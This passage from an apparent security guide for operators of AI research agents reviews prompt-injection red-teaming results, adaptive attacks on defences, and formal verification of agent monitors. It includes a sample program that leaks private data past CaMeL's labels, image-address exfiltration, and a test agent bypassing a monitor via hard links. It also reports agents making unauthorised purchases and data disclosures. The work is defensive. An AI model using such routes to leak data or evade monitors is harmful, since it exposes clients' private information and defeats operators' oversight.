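Zou and colleagues then reran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all of them. These attacks had all worked at least once, so a random set would have succeeded less often. The models tested are also now old.

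In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against every model, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The models' scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to how well they resisted attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition and helped design it, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which limits the potential for bias.

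The number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Dziemian's employer, Gray Swan, ran the competition and sells red teaming. The rate also applies only to inputs that contain an attack, and the research agent might read a thousand pages without encountering one.

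Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants knew more than real attackers would. But the rates are probably too low in another respect, because they average over novices and experts. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One participant wrote all 63 attacks based on a template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and an attacker that skilled would presumably do much better than the average.

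An operator can't copy these rates into its own register. The organisers switched off some vendors' usual filters and most models' step-by-step reasoning, and they compared models rather than whole deployments.

### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences look strong because their developers tested them on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. Some of the 12 protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the developer's rules.

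Nasr and colleagues mostly used automated loops that suggest an attack, score how well it works, and use the score to improve the next one. They bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported success rates near zero. For example:

- Two defences that rely on the prompt, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the outside text, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.
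- A model trained to resist injection went from 2% to 96%.
- Attacks got past three of the four filters that scan for injected text more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.
- One defence runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the actions. The success rate was 76% for an attacker who knew nothing about the defence and 95% for one who knew how it worked.

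Human red teamers collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69%. More than 500 people took part in the competition, and a scenario counted as a success if any one of them succeeded, so this doesn't mean that each person was better than the software.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, assuming an attacker with plenty of computing power. An operator also cares about how much effort an attack takes. A filter that stops only attackers who make little effort can still reduce the likelihood that untargeted attacks on the research agent succeed, and Nasr and colleagues call filters useful but limited.

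Developers now publish both kinds of result in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Recent models do very well in tests with fixed attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from about 1,800 attacks in its competitions. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. On nearly the same benchmark, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. The two companies' benchmark runs used slightly different attacks and safeguards, so the 1.0% and 8.5% figures are only roughly comparable.

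Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give "a false sense of security", and reports results from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. The company trained Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer models. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All three models had step-by-step reasoning switched on. The probes in the last column are an extra safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

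| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one, so the ranking of models can depend on the attacker. The probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded fell only from 38 to 36, so the probes made little difference against an attacker who can try 200 times.

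Anthropic fairly calls this a highly permissive test, because Shade practised on the same scenarios it was scored on. CAISI's held-back tasks avoided that problem. The Fable 5.1 figures also come from a mixture of models. When a separate safeguard flags a possible cybersecurity risk, it passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging about Fable 5.1, although the safeguard determined which requests reached it. But the combined figure is the relevant one for a customer who uses Fable 5.1 for similar coding work, because that customer gets the mixture too.

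### What a clean result supports

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to get the dummy note out of the research agent, and none succeeds. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of such a clean result is

P(no success in 300) = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. An agent with a true rate above 1% would therefore fail the test at least 95% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the *95% upper bound*. For other clean tests of reasonable size, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

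A bound of 1% is weaker than it may sound. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing the test, since 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22. If it later meets 1,000 attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The operator would need about 3,000 clean attempts to lower the bound to 0.1%. This is feasible with automated attacks but expensive with human testers.

The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If testers write ten attack texts and run each 30 times, they learn a lot about those ten texts but little about any others. Even if all ten fail every time, the result only supports an upper bound of about 26% on the share of such texts that would work. The same issue arises in Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 as a browser agent, where no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each and the strongest safeguards on. The upper bound on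 the success rate is about 0.3% if these count as 1,100 independent attempts, but 2.7% if they count as 110 scenarios. The higher figure is safer for an operator whose own scenario wasn't tested.

An adaptive attacker causes a deeper problem, because the calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of 8,000 attempts against Opus 5. If those attempts were independent, the margin of error would be less than half a percentage point. The stronger version then succeeded 90.93% of the time on the same scenarios. More attempts by the earlier version would have narrowed the margin of error, but they couldn't have predicted how often a better attacker would succeed.

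An attacker can also rent the same model, build a rough copy of the research agent, and practise on it without the operator knowing. At a success rate of 0.5%, finding a text that works takes 200 attempts on average. That text's chance of working again is then far above 0.5%. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. The operator might therefore estimate its risk from a rate of one in 200, then face a single attack with an even chance of success. The copy won't be exact, which helps the operator somewhat, but CAISI's attacks carried over to environments that their developers hadn't used.

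Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can't prove a defence robust, only fail to prove it broken. Still, a good test that finds no successful attack rules out easy ones and suggests that a successful attack would take more skill or time than the testers had. The operator should limit its claim to what was tested, for example that three testers who knew the agent's design made 300 attempts over two weeks on a named version, and none got the dummy note out. A reader can then judge whether a likely attacker would try harder than the testers did.

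A single successful attack, by contrast, disproves an operator's claim that no text on a web page can make the agent write outside its reports folder, whatever happened in the other 299 attempts. Proving such a claim requires a different method, which works only for some kinds of defence.

### How a finding changes the register

Suppose the testers make 400 attempts on the research agent. The address check works every time, so the dummy note never reaches their web server. But in 12 attempts the planted text makes the agent copy the note into its report, which in real use might go to another client. While copying the agent's memory for the test, the testers also find two old notes about a real client's plans that weren't supposed to be there.

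| Entry | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Leak through a web address: impact | 2, because memory holds no client material | 5, because it does |
| Leak through a web address: likelihood | 2, because the software opens only addresses from the search engine | 2, with the test as evidence for this version of the agent |
| Leak through a report | No row | Impact 5, likelihood 3 |

The two notes led to the most important change, although finding them required no attack. The low impact score depended on a control that wasn't working. The operator can delete the notes, but shouldn't return the score to 2 until something more reliable than an instruction to staff keeps client material out.

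The likelihood of the new row needs an extra step. A rate of 12 in 400 is 3%, and with so few successes the true rate for such attacks could easily be anywhere from 2% to 5%. But that is a rate per attack, while the register needs a chance per year. If the agent meets about ten pages with such text in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

This falls in band 3 if that band covers 10% to 50%. The test has replaced one guess with a measurement, but the number of planted pages is still a guess. The operator should assume that a targeted attack by someone who has practised has a much higher chance of success than 3%.

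Success rates are also more useful listed separately for each action than as one average. CAISI's five harmful actions ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. The average of 57% is a poor guide to the risk of either. CAISI argues that a low success rate for stealing data is no reason to ignore it, because the harm would be so great. Running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and very harmful, so it belongs at the top of a register.

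The results from Nasr and colleagues suggest that blocking the exact text that testers used in a successful attack achieves little, because an attacker can reword it. It is better to change what the attack can reach, for example by giving the agent an empty memory whenever it writes for a client. The testers should then attack the new version with new texts, since repeating the old ones only shows whether the old problem is fixed.

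### What tests miss

A test covers only the tools that the testers attacked. VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer ones have replaced. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model controlled a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. An operator that saw only the coding result might have thought the model was almost immune to attack.

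In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, far fewer attempts succeeded in a graphical interface (two of 2,800) than in coding, so the operator cannot assume that graphical interfaces are always the weak point. Because results can vary this much between tools, the operator has no evidence about a tool that someone adds after the test.

Each new version of the model also needs a new test, and versions change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. Small differences in settings matter too. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had run with step-by-step reasoning on because the default setting had changed. An operator could make the same mistake and test an agent that differs from the one its staff use.

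Slow attacks are also easy to miss. Dziemian and colleagues' competition tested only attacks that worked within one turn of a conversation, so an attack that waits in the research agent's notes until a later task would have counted as a failure. Testers can check for such attacks quickly by having the agent read the poisoned page, clearing the conversation but keeping the memory, and then giving it an unrelated task.

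Finally, testers who look for attacks can miss accidents. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces made difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Astra caused some unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a disclosure of data, in 3.4% of cases. A policy that told it when to ask the user for approval lowered this only to 3.0%, and disclosures of data didn't become rarer (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same policy lowered the overall rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

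In one OpenAI test, Astra never attacked a decoy that would have let it cheat on a hard problem, but OpenAI writes that this doesn't show the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. The same statistics apply with or without an attacker, except that accidents don't adapt to the operator's controls. A rate measured on a representative sample of tasks therefore predicts future accidents better than future attacks.

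For the research agent, a likely accident is a report that cites sources the agent never opened. Testers could spend two weeks planting text on web pages without checking any citations. The operator can test for this without security specialists by giving the agent a few hundred ordinary requests and comparing the sources in each report with the log of pages it opened.

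## What can formal verification prove about an agent?

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical description of a system meets a stated specification in every case that the proof's assumptions cover. A proof could in principle show that no text on a web page can make the research agent write outside its reports folder. The useful proofs so far concern the ordinary software around the language model.

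### A small proof

Suppose the operator lets the research agent read employees' private files so that reports can build on earlier work. The operator wants to be sure that a planted page can't make the agent send those files out in a web address. One simple way is to put a small program, called a *monitor*, between the language model and its tools. The monitor blocks the agent's web access once it has opened a private file.

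- **Specification:** the agent makes no web request after it has opened a private file.
- **Model:** the monitor stores a value *p*, which starts at 0. Opening a private file sets *p* to 1, and no other action changes it. The monitor carries out a web request only if *p* = 0.
- **Proof:** once the agent opens a private file, *p* is 1. No action sets it back to 0, so *p* is still 1 at every later step, and the monitor refuses every later web request.
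- **Assumptions:** every file and every web request goes through the monitor, the operator has marked all private files as private, the agent starts without any private material, and the program behaves as the model describes.

The proof covers every possible sequence of actions, whatever web pages contain and however the language model reacts to them. This includes sequences that result from attacks nobody has invented yet. The proof shows that no attack of this class exists under these assumptions, while the test of 300 attempts showed only that nobody found one.

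But the assumptions can fail. The testers in the previous section found two old notes about a client's plans in the agent's memory. The agent therefore starts with private material while *p* is still 0, and a planted page could make it leak the notes. The proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to the operator's agent.

### Why the language model stays outside the proof

The operator might prefer a proof that the language model never treats data as instructions. That proof would first need a specification of which sentences the model should follow. Nobody knows how to write one, because the answer depends on what the user meant, which no formula captures. For example, the installation steps on a page are part of the task if an employee asks the agent to follow them, but only data if the employee wanted a summary.

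Even when a specification exists, nobody has a method for proving that a large language model meets it for every possible input text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that a similar problem in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture fool the software, remains unsolved after more than a decade. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as those agents depend on the current class of language models.

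Researchers avoid this problem by assuming that an attacker can make the language model request any action. A proof that holds under that assumption doesn't require understanding the model. They only have to prove that the surrounding software limits what those requests can do, through permissions, isolation and control over where information flows.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind published the CaMeL defence in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It refines Willison's (2023) proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to keep the model that plans separate from the model that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

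Suppose an employee asks the research agent for a report on heat pumps that suits a client whose plans are in a private folder. Under CaMeL, the task would go roughly like this:

1. The *planner*, a language model that sees only the employee's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result under a name. The planner doesn't read the stored text.
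3. A second language model, the *quarantined* model, reads the untrusted text. It has no tools, so it can only return more text.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these origins against a policy. As TechSpot explains, it can block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it.

The program might be:

```
plans   = read_file("private/client-plans")
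results = search("heat pumps in old houses")
page    = open_page(results[0])
costs   = ask_quarantined("List the costs given here", page)
report  = ask_quarantined("Write two pages for this client", costs, plans)
save_report(report)
```

We can add a rule that nothing derived from the user's private files may appear in an outgoing web request. The search and the page request are allowed, because neither uses anything from the private folder. The small monitor would have refused both, since the program opens a private file on its first line.

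Suppose the page contains a planted instruction to open a web address that contains the client's plans. The quarantined model that lists the costs doesn't have the plans and can't open anything. If it copies the planted text into `costs`, the model call that writes the report will receive both that text and the plans, and may well produce such an address. But the private file is one of the origins of `report`, so the interpreter would block any web request that uses any part of it.

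The same rule blocks harmless work. If the planner took search terms from the plans, such as the age of the client's building, the interpreter would have to stop the search or ask the employee.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking part of the AgentDojo test framework. They ran 16 tasks three times each, with and without planted attacks. The attack figures below are totals of the completed runs for both models.

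| | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks | 5 of 622 | 0 of 588 |

The checks may be more useful than these figures suggest. Separating the two models already stopped over 99% of the attacks, which left little for the checks to stop, but those attacks came from a fixed list. Nasr and colleagues found that low attack success rates on such lists often rise sharply once attackers adapt. Separation alone can also fail. In two of the five successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly, so the planner wrote a program that carried out whatever was in the file.

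### Patterns, labels and rules

CaMeL is one of several designs that make an agent more secure by limiting what it can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The table applies the patterns to the research agent.

| Pattern | How it works | What a planted page can still do | What the research agent loses |
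|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the model | It can return links but can't write a report |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Slant the report | It can't follow up a lead it finds on a page |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each page and returns something narrow, such as a number | Falsify the answer for its own page | Free-text summaries |
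| Dual LLM | A planner handles outside text only by name, and a model without tools reads it | Falsify the text behind a name | The planner can't react to what the pages contain |
| Code then execute (CaMeL) | The planner writes a whole program in advance | Slant the report | The program has to anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt once the model has acted on it | Everything it could do before, since this pattern deals with attacks in the prompt | Details of the request |

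The research agent could use the plan-then-execute pattern for routine reports, but almost none of these patterns suit open-ended research, where the agent chooses each page based on what it has just read.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, gives the agent more freedom. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. An *integrity* label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label lists who may read it. Combined data takes the stricter label of each kind. If Ann and Bea may read one file, and Bea and Carl may read another, only Bea may read a summary of both. FIDES can then enforce two policies before a tool call:

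- The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.
- The agent may send data only to people who are all allowed to read it.

FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner, as CaMeL does, but lets the planner read it if needed. FIDES then treats the planner's context as untrusted and blocks it from taking consequential actions. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the text, since a one-word answer is unlikely to carry an attack.

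Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent when they ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. The number fell to 21 with FIDES before they switched on the policies, and to none afterwards. But they had labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, and an operator has no list of the fields that attacks on its own agent will use.

Progent and AgentSpec apply rules to an agent's tool calls without changing its design. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules for each task, such as one that lets the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. The model proposes updates during the task, and a solver (a program that decides logical questions) checks whether each update would allow more than before. Updates that only narrow what the agent may do take effect at once, while any that widen it need approval. On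 AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Each rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example is triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and consults the user if not. Wang and colleagues report that the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code, with delays of only milliseconds. However, a rule can also respond by having the language model examine its own plan, and it then relies on the component that the rules were meant to constrain.

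Neither Progent nor AgentSpec naturally expresses the research agent's rule about private files. A Progent rule can compare an address with a pattern, so it might block any address containing the client's name. It would miss the name in code or in another language, because it checks the text of the address and not where that text came from. An AgentSpec rule could include a custom check of the text's origin, but the operator would have to build the system that tracks it.

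### Enforcing a rule and proving something about it

All four systems enforce a policy while the agent runs, by allowing or blocking one action at a time. A monitor can enforce each rule perfectly and still allow a series of actions that together cause harm. A proof about the policy covers every sequence of actions the policy permits.

Suppose a monitor enforces the rule that the agent may not upload the file of client plans. The agent copies the plans into a scratch file and uploads that. The monitor has applied its rule correctly to both actions, but the plans have left the computer. An attempt to prove that the plans never leave the computer would have exposed this gap, because the proof would fail at the copying step.

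The theorems behind these systems vary a lot. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's set of allowed actions can't grow without approval, which is useful but doesn't establish that the original set was safe. Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, which means that private data can't flow directly into a public output, but it can still leak indirectly. If the agent opens one page when the client is planning a takeover and a different page when it isn't, the owner of either site learns something about the client's plans.

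CaMeL tries to stop some indirect leaks too, but it has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it. One of them, adapted to the research agent, looks like this:

```
quiet  = True
signal = True
if plans_mention_takeover: quiet = False
if quiet:  signal = False
if signal: open_page(attacker_page)
```

If the plans mention a takeover, `quiet` becomes False and the interpreter labels it private. The program then skips the next assignment, so `signal` stays True. The interpreter labels a value only when the program assigns it, so `signal` still counts as public and the page opens. If the plans don't mention a takeover, `signal` becomes False and the page doesn't open, so a visit to the page is enough to reveal that the plans mention one.

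The ordinary Python code around the interpreter creates another leak because it retries a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one more bit until the whole secret has leaked.

An attacker would have trouble using the first leak, because the planner has to write the program and doesn't read web pages. But the example shows that careful developers can track data nearly everywhere and still miss a path.

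### Machine-checked proofs from 2026

Several recent projects have a computer check every step of their proofs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that run commands on a computer. Tether first runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any web requests. It records what the command does, translates this into simple actions such as read, copy or upload, and updates the labels on files and on the agent's context. Tether applies the changes if the policy permits every action and discards them otherwise.

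The policy has 24 rules, written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven properties of the policy hold for every starting state and every sequence of permitted actions. One property, close to the research agent's rule, is that data labelled secret never reaches a host outside the local network. A language model wrote the proofs, which doesn't weaken them, because Lean rejects any faulty step. Since a model can write the proofs, choosing which properties to prove may soon be harder than proving them.

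The proofs cover what happens after Tether translates a command into actions, but not the translation itself. If the translation misses a way of copying a file, the copy loses its label. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an agent they told to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate was 40% against an early version, which overlooked hard links (second names for the same file), and 0% two versions later. The evidence that the translation is secure is still only that nobody has found another attack. The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the network proxy and the Lean software working correctly.

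On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues had refined their policy on runs from these benchmarks, so an operator will probably see more false alarms at first. Some false alarms are hard to avoid. For example, if the agent searches every file for a word, Tether has to assume that the agent has read the secret ones.

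Garby and colleagues went further and used Lean to write the software that runs the agent. They proved that secret data can't affect what an outsider sees, except through whether a program finishes. This rules out leaks like the one through `signal`. Using GPT-5.2 and always enforcing its policy, their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL did with its checks on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

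The agent does so well partly because its planner can declare in advance that it will trust certain outside data. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. With this option turned off, the software blocks that attack, but one of the models completed 30 runs instead of 36.

Useful agents disclose some data on purpose. An assistant that answers meeting requests, for example, has to reveal when its user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares each agent with a hypothetical version that follows the same plan but never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if it has no leak that the hypothetical version doesn't also have. An injected request for the user's calendar creates no new leak if anyone could get the calendar by asking for a meeting, but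 an injected request for a password reset code does create one.

The main result, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, is that any plan is secure in this sense if the monitor uses a *fence*, which permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read. If the monitor withdraws the tools later, an injected instruction could call them in the meantime. The theorem covers only injections that trigger single tool calls, and it excludes language models whose decision to obey an injection depends on the secret data.

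Dongol's theorems don't cover the research agent as first described. They require a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, but this agent's language model chooses each call as it goes. They also assume that a new session clears everything the model has kept from outside text, and the agent keeps notes between tasks. A fence around web access would stop it from requesting a second page after it had read the first. The operator would have to redesign the agent before the theorems could apply to it.

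### What a proof leaves open

The policy may be wrong or incomplete. If an employee keeps client plans in a folder that nobody marked as private, the monitor will follow the policy and let them out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. Good rules also take a long time to write. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years.

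*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to translate prompts and written policies into formally verified rules. This should save a lot of time, but no proof can show that the rules match what the original documents were intended to mean, so a person still has to read the rules.

Actions that the policy permits can also cause harm. The research agent is allowed to write to its reports folder, so planted text could make it overwrite a colleague's good report with a bad one. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that inserts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. They estimate that no formal monitor could judge 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other, because judging them requires understanding the content. *Lean4Agent* (2026), a Lean library for verifying agents' workflows,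 uses a language model to help judge whether each step of a run met its conditions, so that part of the verdict is only as reliable as the model.

False text in the output is the most important gap for the research agent. Under CaMeL or FIDES, a planted page can't choose the agent's tools, but it can still get the quarantined model to recommend a particular heat pump. Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that only change text as successful. That is fair for a system meant to control actions, but a reader of the report might consider a planted recommendation a successful attack.

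Information can leak by routes that the mathematical model omits. Suppose the finished report contains a link to an image, with the client's plans hidden in the image's address. When the employee opens the report, their own software requests the image and sends the plans to the attacker, although the agent made no forbidden request. Dongol's assumptions explicitly exclude this case. Timing can also reveal information. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact wording of a message, and planted text makes the agent try to send a secret instead. The monitor allows this only if the secret matches the approved wording, in which case the message goes out one step early. An attacker who can see when the message is sent then learns that the secret matches the approved wording.

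Finally, most of these systems ask a person for approval when the policy would block an action. That approval overrides the guarantee, so the guarantee can fail when consent fatigue sets in. Formal verification can prove that the system always asks, but not that the person reads the request before approving it.

### Is a narrow guarantee worth the cost?

The cost in usefulness is easy to measure. These are the shares of AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues' agents completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

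| Part of AgentDojo | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent, policy on | FIDES, policy on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Better language models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the loss will remain, because some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. Garby and colleagues quote the developers of a similar system, who found that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

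In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair. Real agents without guarantees often stop to ask for permission, but benchmarks count their tasks as if someone had approved every action. An agent that tracks information flow needs to ask only when an action might break the policy. In their tests, basic tracking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. An agent that knew the policy and planned around it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

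Most of this team works at Microsoft, and several members also developed FIDES. They counted approvals on harmless tasks and assumed that users would say yes, so the figures don't measure whether people would catch an attack. Some of the reduction in approvals comes from having each approval cover more. If an e-mail contains ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to trust the whole e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. If an attacker wrote one of those jobs, that one approval allows it too.

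The best argument for a guarantee is that it doesn't depend on who is attacking. Claude Opus 5 looked much less safe once Anthropic tested it with a stronger automated attacker. But no attacker can get a web request past the small monitor after the agent has opened a private file, unless one of the assumptions fails. The proof also holds for a different language model, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so after a model update the operator has to repeat its penetration tests but not the proof.

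A formal guarantee against leaking a client's plans is worth having for the research agent, because the harm is severe, the rule fits in one sentence, and the agent can do most of its web research before it opens a private file. Nobody can write such a rule against slanted reports, so the operator still needs tests and careful readers to catch them.

The operator should enter each assumption of the proof in the risk register as a control with its own owner. The engineer might be responsible for ensuring that all web traffic goes through the monitor, and the office manager for ensuring that private files are in the marked folder. If someone gives the agent a browser that bypasses the monitor, the operator should rescore the leak risk the same day, even though nobody has found a mistake in the proof.

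## How much does a completed checklist say about safety?

A completed checklist is weak evidence that a deployment is safe, because operators of unsafe deployments complete checklists too. An operator checklist is a list of controls or practices that the operator itself marks as done, such as "least-privilege access" or "input guardrail against prompt injection". It may be all a client sees, since operators have good reasons not to share a risk register or penetration test results. Certificates from outside assessors are usually stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on what the assessor did.

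### Four meanings of a tick

Suppose the research agent's operator ticks "input guardrail against prompt injection", meaning a filter that scans outside text before it enters the prompt. The tick could stand for any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How the agent could still be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail exists on paper | A policy, a design document or an invoice | Nobody connected it |
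| It is installed | The settings of the running agent, and a harmless test text that it blocks | It scans web pages but not the notes in memory |
| It works over time | Logs for the whole period, and alerts when it stops | It catches familiar attacks but not reworded ones |
| It is enough | Adaptive attacks on the whole agent, and a risk owner who accepts what remains | A real attacker is better than the testers |

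Design documents often describe what someone intended to build, so they may list a guardrail that never ran. In a few minutes, an assessor can find out whether the guardrail is installed by putting a known attack phrase on a test page and asking the agent to open it. They should repeat this test for every source of text that enters the prompt, including search results and old notes.

It is harder to establish that the guardrail works over time, because it can stop working while its settings still look right. For example, engineers sometimes let text through unscanned when the guardrail takes too long, so that users aren't kept waiting. One way to check is to compare the number of pages the agent opened with the number the guardrail scanned. If the agent opened 10,000 pages in November and the guardrail scanned 9,400, then 600 pages went into the prompt unscanned.

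Even a guardrail that scans every page may not be enough, since adaptive attacks usually get past such filters. If the worst an attack could do is put the word "marmalade" in a title, the agent may hardly need a guardrail, but if the agent's memory holds a client's plans, the guardrail shouldn't be their only protection. Whether a guardrail is enough therefore depends on the whole agent, and a checklist with one box per control has no place to record that judgment.

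An engineer who ticks the box for a guardrail probably means that it is installed, but the client may think the tick means that the agent is protected. The operator can avoid this honest misunderstanding by writing down which of the two it is claiming.

### How far a tick should move a reader

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it turns up when a claim is true than when the claim is false. Statisticians call this the *likelihood ratio*:

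Likelihood ratio = P(evidence if safe) ÷ P(evidence if unsafe)

Odds of safety afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A deployment is "safe" here if no planted page causes the agent to leak a client's plans within a year. This table uses invented numbers for 200 deployments, half of which are safe.

| Result | Safe deployments | Unsafe deployments | Chance that a deployment with this result is safe |
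|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist complete | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 54% |
| Checklist incomplete | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Attack test passed | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% |
| Attack test failed | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 20% |

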